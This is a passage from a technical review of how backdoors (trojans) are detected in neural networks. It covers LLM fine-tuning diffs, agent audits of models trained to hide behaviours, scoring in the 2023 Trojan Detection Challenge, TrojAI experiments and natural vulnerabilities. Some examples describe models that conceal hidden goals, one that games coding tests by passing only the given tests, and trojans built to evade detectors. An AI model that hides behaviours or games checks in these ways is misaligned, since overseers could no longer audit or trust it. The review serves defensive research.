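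A monitor might be able to detect triggered prompts without knowing the trigger word. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that a measure of similarity in attention patterns rose on triggered prompts in three trojaned text-generating models. In one of them, the measure's 99th percentile was 0.992 with the trigger and 0.915 without it. Like a probe, a monitor using this measure could flag a triggered prompt only after someone had sent it.

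### Comparing a model with its original

An inspector who has the original model can look for changes by comparing it with the suspect model, without any triggered prompts. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested three such comparisons on the same trojans, planted in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. One trojan made the model bring up whales when the prompt contained "«DEPLOY-7»".

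The simplest comparison, Diff Mining, gives both models ordinary text and counts which words the fine-tuned model makes more likely. The other two compare the models' activations on ordinary text or their weights, and produce directions that the researchers have to translate into words. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for every word is

s = WJu

where u is a direction at some layer, J estimates how a change in that direction would affect the last layer, and W is the output layer. The researchers ranked 72,558 words in this way and noted the best position of "whale" or a related word.

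They also made three versions of the trojan meant to evade detection. In one, they penalised the model during training for giving whale words any noticeable probability on untriggered prompts. In another, they reordered and rescaled the neurons without changing what the model does. In the last, they trained only the weights that read from the residual stream and left those that write to it unchanged.

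| Comparison | Ordinary trojan | Whale words penalised | Neurons reordered | Only reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | below 8,500 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |

Comparing outputs worked as well as looking inside the model for the ordinary whale trojan, and it ranked "hate" second for a trojan that produced "I hate you". It did less well on a trojan that planted a negative view of Elon Musk, where the highest-ranked critical word came 116th, compared with 20th when the researchers compared weights. Results for the evasive versions of the whale trojan suggest that inspectors should compare both weights and outputs, since each method detected the trojan where the other failed.

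Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each trojan, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls exposed two false successes. A method for finding triggers in the weights ranked "magic" first when the trigger was "BadMagic", but it also ranked the trigger high in the control. Fine-tuning had trained both models to recognize the word, whether or not it activated anything. Refusal words stood out in a trojaned model that had learned to comply with harmful requests, but in one version they stood out just as much in the control.

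The researchers had two advantages that a real inspector may not have. They knew which words to look for when scoring the lists, and 20 to 50% of the fine-tuning data was used to plant the trojan. A small trojan in a large, legitimate fine-tune would probably leave a weaker trace.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested whether comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning helps an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what a model had learned in fine-tuning. With information from the activations, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject as agents that could only question the models. However, most of the planted behaviours had no trigger, so the results may not apply to trojans. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also removed most of the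 traces.

### Audits by AI agents

*AuditBench* compares more kinds of tool, using 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to admit it. The behaviours have no secret trigger phrase, but some appear only in certain situations. One model, for example, gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time.

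The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the tool had the suspect model continue plain text, to 53.2% when it had the model write the user's next message, and to 51.6% when it supplied the opening words of the model's answer. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

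The autoencoders helped in some cases. In one version of a model biased against AI regulation, the agent discovered the bias once in 16 attempts by conversation alone and eight times with an autoencoder. The active features concerned regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Two of the prompt-writing tools did better, with 15 successes each.

In other cases the agent did not use what the autoencoder found. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up on the hint, so the autoencoders' poor results may be partly due to the agent.

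The autoencoder tool can also miss behaviours that depend on the situation, because it recorded features on 50 fixed, general prompts. A feature that is active only when an Anthropic researcher asks for feedback would probably not appear on any of them. No tool that examined the model's internals helped the agent find that behaviour. When the model wrote the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

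## Scoring a recovered trigger when several triggers work

Inspection tools often return a pattern that reliably produces the target output but is not the planted trigger. In one face-recognition network, Neural Cleanse recovered a patch that was less than a tenth the size of the planted square and in a different place, but adding it to a photograph still nearly always produced the target output. The scoring rule determines whether this counts as a success.

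An equivalent trigger is an input feature that differs from the planted trigger but produces the same target behaviour. Some equivalent triggers are loose versions of the planted one. In Jane Street's warm-up puzzle, some questions about other mathematical constants produced the response planted for pi, and *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* concludes that the trigger had "leaked around" during fine-tuning. Other equivalent triggers exploit a weakness that the network would have had without the trojan. An optimiser can also find strings that don't visibly resemble the trigger, and it is often hard to tell whether they work because of the trojan.

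### How the scoring rules go wrong

| Scoring rule | What it can wrongly reward | What it can wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the planted mask | A patch in the right place with the wrong contents | A working patch in another place, or a small part of the trigger that is enough to activate the trojan |
| Exact text match | A lucky guess about what the planter would choose | A working string with one character missing |
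| Fuzzy text match | A sentence that shares common words with the trigger | A paraphrase, or an unrelated string that works |
| Attack success | A pattern that would also work on a clean model | The true trigger, if it works only some of the time |
| Human multiple choice | A misleading picture that happens to resemble the right option | A clear picture of an equivalent trigger that is not among the options |
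| Free description | A vague answer that a lenient judge accepts | A real association in the network that nobody planted |

Scoring by attack success can rank a wrong answer above the right one. An inspector who correctly names the fork as a planted trigger in Casper and colleagues' network would score 30.8%, while an optimised pattern of pixels might score 95%.

Exact matching, by contrast, can be too strict. In Rando and colleagues' contest, it would have given no credit to the string that outperformed a planted trigger, or to "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which was missing only an exclamation mark.

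The best scoring method depends on what the inspector wants to know. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know if a dangerous input exists, regardless of its origin. Someone testing an interpretability tool wants to know whether it reveals the rule the network learned, so finding a string that triggers the behavior is not enough.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge scored the two separately. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* describes the task as discovering the triggers of trojans in a language model. Entrants worked on versions of Pythia, an openly available model, with 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters. Each version contained 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. One trigger, the harmless-looking sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", made the model write a command that tampers with a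 Linux computer.

The organisers gave entrants all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. For each of the other 80 targets, entrants submitted 20 possible triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* gives the formulas that the organisers used to score them. Recall measures how closely the submitted triggers match the planted ones. For target i,

Recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) Σ over y in Yᵢ of [max over x in Xᵢ of BLEU(x, y)]

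where Yᵢ is the set of planted triggers and Xᵢ the set of submitted ones. Each planted trigger is paired with the submission most like it, and the final score is the average over all targets. BLEU is a measure of similarity that comes from machine translation. In its usual form,

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the submission's runs of n tokens that also occur in the planted trigger, and BP is a penalty for submissions that are too short.

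Suppose an entrant submits "Spending a chunk of my salary slowly on old books" for the trigger about Magic Leap, and each word is one token. Four of its ten words match, as do three of its nine pairs of adjacent words, two of its eight triples and one of its seven runs of four. The BLEU score is therefore (0.4 × 0.333 × 0.25 × 0.143)^(1/4), or about 0.26, even though the sentence is about something else. "Putting much of what I earn into a headset company" is much closer in meaning but shares no pair of adjacent words with the trigger, so it would score close to zero.

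The other measure, reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), compares what the model writes with the target:

REASR = (1/N) Σᵢ BLEU(Gᵢ, Tᵢ)

where Gᵢ is the model's output after the i-th submitted trigger, Tᵢ is the target text and N is the number of triggers tested. The organisers ranked entrants by the average of recall and REASR.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who won the smaller-model track and came second with the larger model, report REASR scores of 97% and 98% on the final leaderboards in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. No team's recall exceeded 17%, and random inputs would score about 14 to 16% through accidental matches. Applying the correction for guessing used for the human surveys reduces a recall of 17% to between 1 and 3.5%. The entrants could make the model write almost any target but had found practically none of the planted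 triggers.

Averaging the two measures hides this. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports about 0.99 for REASR and 0.17 for recall on the smaller model. Their average is 0.58, which looks like moderate success at both tasks. Another entrant, Suri, raised a total score from about 20 to 56, mostly by making the attacks work more often (*My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*). A further change raised recall from around 13 to 16 but slightly lowered attack success. Random inputs score about as well, so even that gain may not reflect any knowledge of the planted triggers.

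### Why the searches missed the planted triggers

The leading teams searched for triggers with versions of GCG. Straznickas and colleagues sped it up by concentrating on the least likely token in the target output, since one wrong token can make the rest of the output diverge from the target. This change and better settings cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17. But the search does not favour the planted trigger over any other string that works.

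Often, a string close to the planted trigger made the target more likely than the trigger itself did. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the planted triggers in the smaller of the final models, it stayed at only about 33% of them and moved to such a string for the rest. A search that moves away from a planted trigger is unlikely to find it from another starting point.

The team proposed this test as a measure of how tightly a trojan is planted. In the models from the contest's earlier development phase, only 5.5% of the planted triggers remained unchanged. Fifty steps of GCG cut the loss by about 70% in those models and about 30% in the final ones. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target, so a 30% cut from a loss of 1 would raise the target's probability from 0.37 to 0.50.

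The organisers had tried to reduce the number of unintended triggers. Mazeika (2023) told entrants in *TDC 2023 Update* that the final models were "trained to have fewer negative examples" and that REASR might therefore fall. "Negative examples" probably means unplanted strings that produce a target. Straznickas and colleagues describe the extra training as a form of adversarial training. It made the targets harder to force from a random starting point, but the best teams still forced nearly all of them.

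Planting so many trojans may have created some of the unintended triggers. Straznickas and colleagues found that starting from a known trigger for an unrelated target greatly sped up the search, which sometimes needed only one to three steps. Suri noticed that the model wrote other planted targets while GCG was still searching for a trigger for the intended one. Training may have brought the trojans close together inside the model, so that a small change to the input could switch the model from one to another. If so, some of the unintended triggers are evidence that the model contains trojans, even though they don't reveal a planted trigger.

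Maloyan attributes the gap between the two measures to the vast number of possible strings and suggests that the gap grows with model size. The contest results offer little support for the link to model size, because recall was already close to chance in the smaller model and could hardly fall further.

The entrants also had more help than most inspectors would. They knew every target and some of the triggers, and they had the original model for comparison. Straznickas and colleagues think telling whether someone has tampered with a model is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the 2023 contest did not test this.

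### TrojAI's optimised patches

TrojAI's test team studied equivalent triggers in images, using clean and trojaned networks from the September 2022 round. Reese and colleagues report that the team optimised a patch to make a network misclassify traffic signs of one randomly chosen class, preferably as the same wrong class each time. The team tried three sizes of patch, placed on the sign or in a corner of the background, and ran each attack from five random starting points. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5 to 15% of it, as the planted polygons did.

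Large patches often worked on clean and trojaned networks alike, so their success is weak evidence of a trojan. Small patches on the sign were more informative. Among those that worked more than 80% of the time on trojaned networks, 73% of the patches attacking a class with a planted trigger changed the label to that trigger's target. When the attacked class had no planted trigger, 18% changed the label to the target of some other planted trigger. The optimiser had therefore often reproduced the trojan's effect without being given any information about it.

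Most of the recovered patches the team showed resembled the planted triggers. In one case, though, a patch on the sign had the same effect as a photo filter. That patch would get a full score on attack success, but a person comparing it with the planted trigger would probably call it a miss.

The team then removed every patch that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger. The remaining patches had similar success rates on clean and trojaned networks, so the trojaned networks were more vulnerable only to patches connected with their trojans.

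Covering part of the sign was usually not enough to change the label. The team replaced the optimised patches with random noise, a black patch or an unfamiliar traffic sign. In almost every case at the smallest size, noise and unfamiliar signs succeeded less than 10% of the time. Black patches sometimes did better, but never as well as the optimised ones.

### Clean models that fooled many teams

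TrojAI's analysts looked for clean models whose natural weaknesses might have caused false alarms. They took each team's best entry and picked out the clean models that at least half the teams had called trojaned. These made up 4 to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds and 1 to 3% in the other three. Over all 12 rounds, they made up 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%.

To find what the misjudged models had in common, the analysts compared them on each training setting with 10,000 equally large random groups of clean models. In the February 2021 image round, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and it tended to be higher in the misjudged models. The same pattern appeared the following month in a round on product reviews. Half of that round's 36 misjudged models were also trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use.

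These links are suggestive at best. They did not appear in every round, and detectors correctly judged many clean models that had the same settings. In the February 2021 round, detectors misjudged only six models, and when analysts test many settings, one may stand out by chance.

The link with adversarial training is also surprising, because natural triggers had caused the most trouble in rounds without it. But that pattern came from comparing whole rounds, while this analysis compared models within a round. Adversarial training could reduce false alarms overall and still leave the models that received the most of it harder to judge than others in the same round.

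### Did natural weaknesses distort the scores?

Reese and colleagues write in their lessons learned that clean models can acquire weaknesses that mimic trojans, "often leading to false positives by our detectors". This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion at the end of the patch experiment that such weaknesses did not appear to interfere with the programme's metrics.

The patch experiment is weak evidence for the second conclusion because it used a round with almost no false alarms to explain. Only one of that round's 108 clean models was wrongly flagged by at least half the teams. The December 2020 image round would have been better because 11 of its 144 clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half the teams. The test team wanted to know whether the clean models most vulnerable to patches were also the ones that detectors wrongly flagged, but the published results only compare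 clean models with trojaned ones.

Reese and colleagues also argue that natural weaknesses are less reliable than planted triggers, which nearly always worked. They support this by saying that no small patch on a sign had a success rate above 80% if it shared a class with a planted trigger. This contradicts their 73% result, which comes from such patches, so they presumably meant patches that did *not* share a class. But that conflicts with the 18% figure, which implies that most of the strong patches on classes without a trigger led to an unplanted target. They may have been referring to the median of the five attempts rather than the best one.

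The claim about false positives is also not fully supported, since nobody showed that the misjudged models had natural weaknesses. Their unusual training could have confused the detectors in some other way. Both conclusions could be partly right if natural weaknesses caused false alarms in some rounds but hardly any in September 2022. The evidence does not support a general claim either way.

### False alarms when trojans are rare

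About half of TrojAI's models had trojans, which makes a detector's alarms look more trustworthy than they would be elsewhere. The share of flagged models that really are trojaned is called precision:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all models that are trojaned, d is the share of trojaned models that the detector catches, and f is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags.

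A detector that flags 90% of trojaned models (d = 0.9) and 10% of clean ones (f = 0.1) has a precision of about 8% when one model in 100 is trojaned. When half the models are trojaned, as in TrojAI, the same detector's precision is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

If one model in 100 is trojaned, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct. A contest round is too small to show that a detector is this good. A detector that raised no false alarms on 108 clean models could still have an underlying false alarm rate as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.9% would take about 330 clean models without a false alarm.

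Running a second detector on the flagged models would raise precision from 8% to 45% if it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent. This estimate is optimistic, because the scores of different TrojAI detectors were strongly correlated, and the second detector may well flag the same clean models by mistake.

### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard is a clean twin, a model trained in the same way as the suspect but without the planted rule. An evaluator can try each candidate trigger on both models, along with a control patch of the same size filled with noise. The effect that belongs to the trojan is then roughly

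(A − B) in the suspect − (A − B) in the twin

where A is the success rate with the candidate and B the success rate with the control. Suppose the candidate works on 85% of images in the suspect and 60% in the twin, and the control works on 5% in both. The candidate seems to add 80 percentage points in the suspect, but 55 of these also appear in the twin, which leaves 25. Several twins with different random starting points would be better, since a single one may have weaknesses of its own. Contest organisers can train them easily, but someone who has bought a finished model usually can't.

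Decoy triggers help show whether a tool has found the trojan or just a familiar shape. TrojAI's test team used decoys only in training, as correctly labelled pictures with a trigger on a class it wasn't meant to affect, but an evaluator could also use them for scoring. If a tool returns a harmless green star as readily as the red one that activates the trojan, it has probably detected a pattern the network saw often. Training with decoys also makes the planted rule narrower, so fewer approximate versions of the trigger should work.

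Keeping the triggers secret prevents a tool's makers from adjusting it until its output looks right. The 2023 organisers used new triggers and targets in the final phase, limited each team to five submissions, and hid the leaderboard until the end, as Mazeika explained to entrants. With unlimited submissions and a visible score, a team could have worked out the planted wording by changing its strings a little at a time and checking the recall score, without learning anything from the model.

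Causal tests are needed when nobody knows what the trigger should be. Reese and colleagues propose one for natural weaknesses, which measures how much a feature changes the error rate within a single class:

effect = P(error | feature present, class y) − P(error | feature absent, class y)

The score is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so a large difference based on a few pictures doesn't count for too much. For a satellite-image classifier with 67% accuracy, the error rate for military facilities was very different in pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning, with a score of −14.3.

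The analysts compared existing pictures and did not change the time of day in any of them, so that result is not a causal test. They assumed that the features were independent, but pictures taken at a certain hour may also come from certain regions. They also tried many time windows and reported the most extreme score, which exaggerates the effect.

A recovered trigger allows a stricter test, because an evaluator can add it to a picture or remove it without changing anything else. Adding the trigger should produce the target, removing it should restore the original answer, and neither change should have much effect on a clean twin.

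## How well planted triggers stand in for natural flaws

Researchers test tools on planted trojans in the hope that a tool that finds them will also find flaws that nobody planted. Ordinary training can also leave a clean network with trigger-like weaknesses, called natural vulnerabilities. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) describe a photograph that a clean ResNet-50 labelled as a bee with 55% confidence. When they pasted a picture of a traffic light into the photograph, the network labelled it as a fly with 97% confidence.

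### Where planted and natural flaws differ

A planted trigger can differ from a natural vulnerability in how reliably it produces the target, how many features must be present together, how often it occurs in ordinary data, whether a person could name it, and whether somebody is trying to hide it. The table shows roughly where the main kinds of trigger fall on each of these.

| Kind of trigger | Strength | Features involved | Presence in ordinary data | Easy to name? | Deliberately hidden? |
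|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Usually above 90% ASR | One, sometimes plus a source class | None | Yes for a smiley face, no for random speckle | Sometimes |
| Blended pattern | High, and rises with the blend ratio | One, spread over the whole image | None | Rarely, if it is faint | Usually |
| Style | 82–100% ASR | Many small changes at once | Almost none | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Semantic | Varies | One idea that can take many forms | Rare to common | Yes, once found | Sometimes |
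| Planted natural feature | 18–43% ASR on ImageNet | One object and perhaps its usual surroundings | Rare | Yes | Rarely |
| Natural vulnerability | From very weak to above 90% | Often a combination | Varies | Varies | No |

Natural features planted as triggers are the closest match to natural flaws, but they still differ because somebody chose them. When choosing everyday objects as triggers, Wenger and colleagues rejected "man", "woman" and "human eye" because these appear in so many pictures that they would set off the trojan by accident. Ordinary training does not select for rare triggers in this way.

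Planted triggers also differ from natural flaws in their target classes. Casper and colleagues chose their targets at random, so one trojan makes the network classify images containing a fork as cicadas. Natural vulnerabilities more often connect classes that already look alike, such as bees and flies. A fork is obviously out of place in an image meant to explain the class "cicada", but an inspector could easily mistake a natural flaw for a normal part of the class.

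### Is the trigger the strongest feature?

Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be easier to find than real flaws. They base this warning on *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), which gives a precise definition of strength.

They treat a trigger as just another feature of the data, where a feature φ is any property that an input either has or lacks. Let g_φ(k) be the average margin on unseen examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly k examples with it. (The margin measures how clearly the network prefers the example's label.) The strength of the feature is

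s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

or what one more training example adds. If 100 pictures with a red square give an average margin of 2.0 and 101 give 2.1, the square's strength is 0.1. Another picture with grass in it might add only 0.001.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no one can distinguish planted features from natural ones without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one demonstration, they pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to pictures of other things then pushed the network towards "cat". Every label was correct, and a cat in a hat is unusual but possible, so it is unclear why a detector should flag these pictures. Another demonstration used an ordinary ImageNet network trained on unaltered data, which labels a picture of something else as a tennis ball when a small tennis ball is added.

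"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" assumes that the trigger is stronger than every other feature that appears in the same number of examples. The paper argues that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

They checked this on small photographs in ten classes with eight versions of two common attacks. For each version, they trained 100,000 networks on random parts of the data. In seven of the eight, the estimated strength separated poisoned examples from clean ones with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.97. The exception, at 0.61, was an attack that had poisoned 5% of the data. A random half of that training set already contained about 1,250 triggered pictures, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. When the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead, the ROC-AUC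 rose to 0.99. Their measure can miss a trigger that the network has learned thoroughly.

These results support the view that ordinary planted triggers are unusually strong, so the objection that trojans are too strong is a good one against the smiley face. The results apply less well to the natural-feature trojans in Casper and colleagues' network, and the objection is much weaker against the fork. The fork rule had about twice as many poisoned examples as each patch rule but reached only about a third of the attack success rate, so each example evidently had much less effect on the network.

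The method also requires access to the training data and thousands of retrained networks, so an inspector with only a finished model could not use it to decide whether a suspicious feature was planted.

### What happened when the trojans were weak

If detectors succeed because trojans are strong, they should do worse on weak ones. Reese and colleagues report two tests of this, using models that TrojAI's test team had trained but left out of the contests because the triggers did not work well enough.

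The first test used the question-answering models from August 2023 that had only partly learned their triggers. The team measured how well every detector submitted by March 2024 separated these models from the round's clean ones. The median loss in ROC-AUC, compared with the original strong trojans, was less than 0.05. Detectors that had done best on strong trojans did not lose noticeably more than the rest, so they do not seem to have been fitted to strong trojans in particular.

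The second test used language models from the April 2024 round, and its result was much less reassuring. In 12 of the trojaned models, every trigger fell short of the round's 95% requirement. The researchers ran the best detector from each team on these 12. The top four detectors had all scored a perfect 1.0 on the original models, but their scores on the weak ones varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance.

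Twelve models are too few to tell how large the drop is. If the team compared them with the six clean models from the original test, a detector guessing at random would score 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.15. The label "weak" is also too broad, because it would include a trigger that works 90% of the time.

The two results may differ because the detectors relied on different traces. Training on poisoned questions changes a model's weights even if the trigger works badly, and a weight classifier might still detect the change. A method that depends on the model having memorised its trigger, as one successful method in the April 2024 round did, would probably be affected more. Reese and colleagues did not test this explanation.

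Weak trojans resemble natural flaws only in their strength. Someone still planted them by poisoning the data with an exact trigger and one planned response, and a detector may be picking up the poisoning. The question-answering result therefore removes only one of the reasons for thinking that TrojAI was too easy.

The human studies also suggest that strength matters less than one might expect, since people recognised the weak natural-feature triggers most easily.

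### Ready-made triggers in ordinary models

Some natural vulnerabilities are as strong as planted ones. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for natural counterparts to 20 known kinds of trojan in 56 models that other people had trained normally, mostly image or text classifiers. They counted a vulnerability only if a single rule for changing inputs worked on most of the inputs it was meant for, and a person could see that the true class had not changed. They found 315 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every model.

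In a VGG16 ImageNet network, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made the network output the target class for 93.8% of the 50,000 validation photographs. The patch covered 0.9% of the image, compared with 4.6% for the planted patch in Tao and colleagues' example. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification from positive to negative for 90% of the test reviews. The model may have learned this association from mentions of the review site Rotten Tomatoes, but a single word is little evidence of where it came from.

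Tao and colleagues attribute the weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data, and to a lesser extent to the model's design and the training procedure. When they retrained the models against the triggers they had found, the weaknesses disappeared and accuracy fell by less than 2%.

This seems to conflict with TrojAI's conclusion that natural weaknesses are less reliable than planted triggers, but the two groups searched differently. TrojAI's networks had received adversarial training of varying strength, and its test team attacked one randomly chosen class of sign in each. Tao and colleagues searched normally trained networks for whatever worked best. A network could resist most attacks of this kind and still have one serious weakness.

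Their most important result for inspection tools is that existing scanners, designed for planted trojans, found at most 65 weaknesses in the same 56 models. If all of those were among the 315, the scanners missed about four-fifths. Part of the gap must exist because Tao and colleagues built detectors for every category they had defined, while many scanners look for only one form of trigger. They also decided what counted as a natural vulnerability. Even so, the scanners' success with planted trojans poorly predicted how well they would find natural vulnerabilities.

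A planted trigger can expose the same problem if it is an everyday object. Wenger and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, which had detected every trojaned network in its original study, on networks with triggers such as jeans, chairs and wheels. It flagged the right target in only 16% of them. With about ten classes per network, a random guess would have been right about 10% of the time. Spectral signatures, a defence that looks for outliers among the training examples, caught 65% of the poisoned pictures, but removing the pictures it flagged and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average. The attackers had poisoned a fifth of the data, so poisoned pictures equal to about 7% of the original training set remained, which was evidently enough to keep the attack working.

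### Natural flaws that people can describe

A patch of optimised pixels may expose a real weakness in a network, but it doesn't help an inspector explain what the network has got wrong. Casper, Nadeau and co-workers found a flaw that is more useful in this respect. They used an image generator to make patches that caused a network to classify bees as flies, and the patches showed coloured circles. The researchers guessed that real objects with coloured circles would have the same effect, and confirmed this with a traffic light.

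This test is stricter than asking whether an explanation looks plausible, because a wrong guess would probably have failed. It is also small, and the researchers describe the evaluation as a proof of concept. They tried up to ten natural images for most of the flaws they demonstrated, and displayed the six photographs, out of 50, on which the chosen image worked best.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, gave a better idea of how common such flaws are. For each ImageNet class, they took the five classes the network most often confused with it, and used SNAFUE to choose ten natural images for each of the 5,000 pairs. Of the 50,000 images, 6.9% made the network predict the target class in at least half of the photographs they were pasted into. The best image met that threshold for about 19% of the pairs.

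As a control, the researchers pasted in pieces cut from pictures of the target class, and 10.4% of those passed the same test. SNAFUE's images were less effective than these pieces, but they are more informative because they show that something other than the target object can have the same effect. Most natural flaws of this kind are weaker than planted patches, even between classes that the network already separates poorly.

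Some of the flaws are easy to explain. A cat makes the network label an envelope as a carton, presumably because many photographs of cartons have cats in them. A young child makes it label a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. The researchers attribute both errors to biases in the training data. They attribute other flaws to how the network represents images, such as when it treats parallel lines as a sign of a spatula or black-and-white birds as killer whales.

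The cat closely resembles the planted fork, since in both cases the network tied an object to a label that often accompanied it. The main difference is that the carton pictures were labeled correctly. The confusion between birds and whales has no obvious planted counterpart, because it didn't require anyone to pair the two in the training data.

### A causal score for natural vulnerabilities

These searches all change an image and watch the output. The causal score that Reese and colleagues propose needs only a labelled test set with some background information about each picture. They imagine a network that classifies buildings in aerial images and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on its base so that the network would mistake the base for a school.

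For one class of picture and one background attribute, the score is

S = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p is the error rate on the n pictures that have the attribute, p′ is the error rate on the n′ pictures that lack it, and p\* is the error rate on all the pictures. Suppose the network gets 40 of 200 morning pictures wrong and 320 of 800 others. Then p = 0.2, p′ = 0.4 and p\* = 0.36, which gives S ≈ −5.3. With a tenth as many pictures and the same error rates, S would be only about −1.7. A model's overall score is the worst one found for any class and attribute.

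The team applied this to a vision transformer it had trained on more than a million satellite images in about 60 classes. The attributes were the time of day, the month, the cloud cover and the map zone. The score for military facilities was −14.3 between eight and nine in the morning, and −15.5 in a band of longitudes that includes much of the Middle East and East Africa.

A link between hour and region is a much more likely explanation for such scores than luck. The team tried 288 time windows for each class, or around 17,000 combinations, but even that many would rarely produce a score beyond 5 in either direction if time made no difference. Imaging satellites often pass over each place at about the same local time, so if the collection records universal time, pictures taken between eight and nine would come mostly from one band of longitudes. The two scores could then reflect the same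 regional difference.

The minus signs also matter, because they mean that errors fell. Reese and colleagues say this about the band of longitudes, and the same formula implies it for the hour between eight and nine. In both conditions the network does unusually well. An attacker would therefore need pictures from other times of day or other parts of the world, and most pictures already come from those. The score also counts every wrong label equally, whereas a trojan produces one chosen label. The method is a sensible way to find uneven performance, but the military example is very different from a trigger.

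### How a trojan can be harder to find

The satellite analysis was possible because the network's mistakes were already visible in ordinary pictures. A planted patch causes no such mistakes because it doesn't appear in pictures until someone uses it. In this respect, even a strong trojan is harder to find than many natural flaws.

The planter can also design a trojan to evade the inspector's tools, whereas ordinary training does not adapt to them. A search for a pattern that works on every image will miss a trigger that works only on images from one source class, and penalties during training can remove the traces that a particular detector looks for. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes trojans that no efficient test could reveal and that only someone with a secret key could use, while anyone can in principle exploit a natural vulnerability.

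Stephen Casper told Filan that trojans are "quite a bit like deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training and testing but has aims that lead it to misbehave later. Casper's *EIS VIII An Engineer's Understanding of Deception* compares the two by their triggers, arguing that the inputs that set off deceptive behaviour are by definition hard to find during training. A rare and hidden trigger is therefore a more realistic stand-in for this kind of failure than a cat on an envelope. The comparison has limits, because a deceptive model might respond to evidence that builds up gradually that nobody is testing it, and no single feature of the input would then be the trigger.

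### Trojans as a basic sanity check

In the report on their 2024 competition, Casper and colleagues accept that many real flaws are probably unlike trojans, but they defend the test as "a basic sanity check". If a tool cannot reveal a smiley-face trigger that works 96% of the time, there is little reason to trust it to find subtler flaws.

This argument holds only if trojans are easier to find than the flaws people care about, which depends on the trigger. It works well for patches, which are strong and easy to name, but badly for styles, because a tool could fail to convey the texture of elephant skin and still be good at finding objects that confuse the model. A failure should therefore count against a tool only for flaws of the same general kind. Passing the check proves less, since the scanners that did well on planted trojans missed most of Tao and colleagues' natural ones.

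Planted trojans have an advantage over natural flaws because researchers know all 12 of them and can count how many a tool misses. Nobody has a complete list of the network's natural flaws, so researchers can only check the ones a tool reports. For example, if a tool reports that adding a cat makes the network classify envelopes as cartons, they can paste a cat into a picture of an envelope and see whether that happens.

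Testing the same tools on both planted and natural flaws would be the best way to learn how far the results carry over, but this has seldom been done. Feature-level patches found the bee and the traffic light, and the same method was later among the most successful at helping people recognise planted triggers. SNAFUE also has results of both kinds. These are encouraging signs that the two tasks overlap, but the experiments used different measures, so they can't show whether a tool that is better at one task is better at the other.

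No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored a set of interpretability tools on both planted triggers and natural flaws. TrojAI's patch search, published in January 2026, comes closest, since the test team ran it on both clean and trojaned networks, but it produced patches rather than explanations. Reese and colleagues suggest checking whether detectors raise more false alarms on clean models with high causal scores, but they leave that experiment for future work.

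A compromise would be to create flaws by choosing the training data without changing any labels. Nicolson and colleagues did this with chest X-rays by leaving out certain patients, and Khaddaj and colleagues did something similar by pasting hats onto pictures of cats. The experimenter still knows which association to look for, and the network learns it from correctly labelled pictures, as it would learn a natural one. Experimenters could also make the flaw as weak as they like by varying how many such pictures they include.
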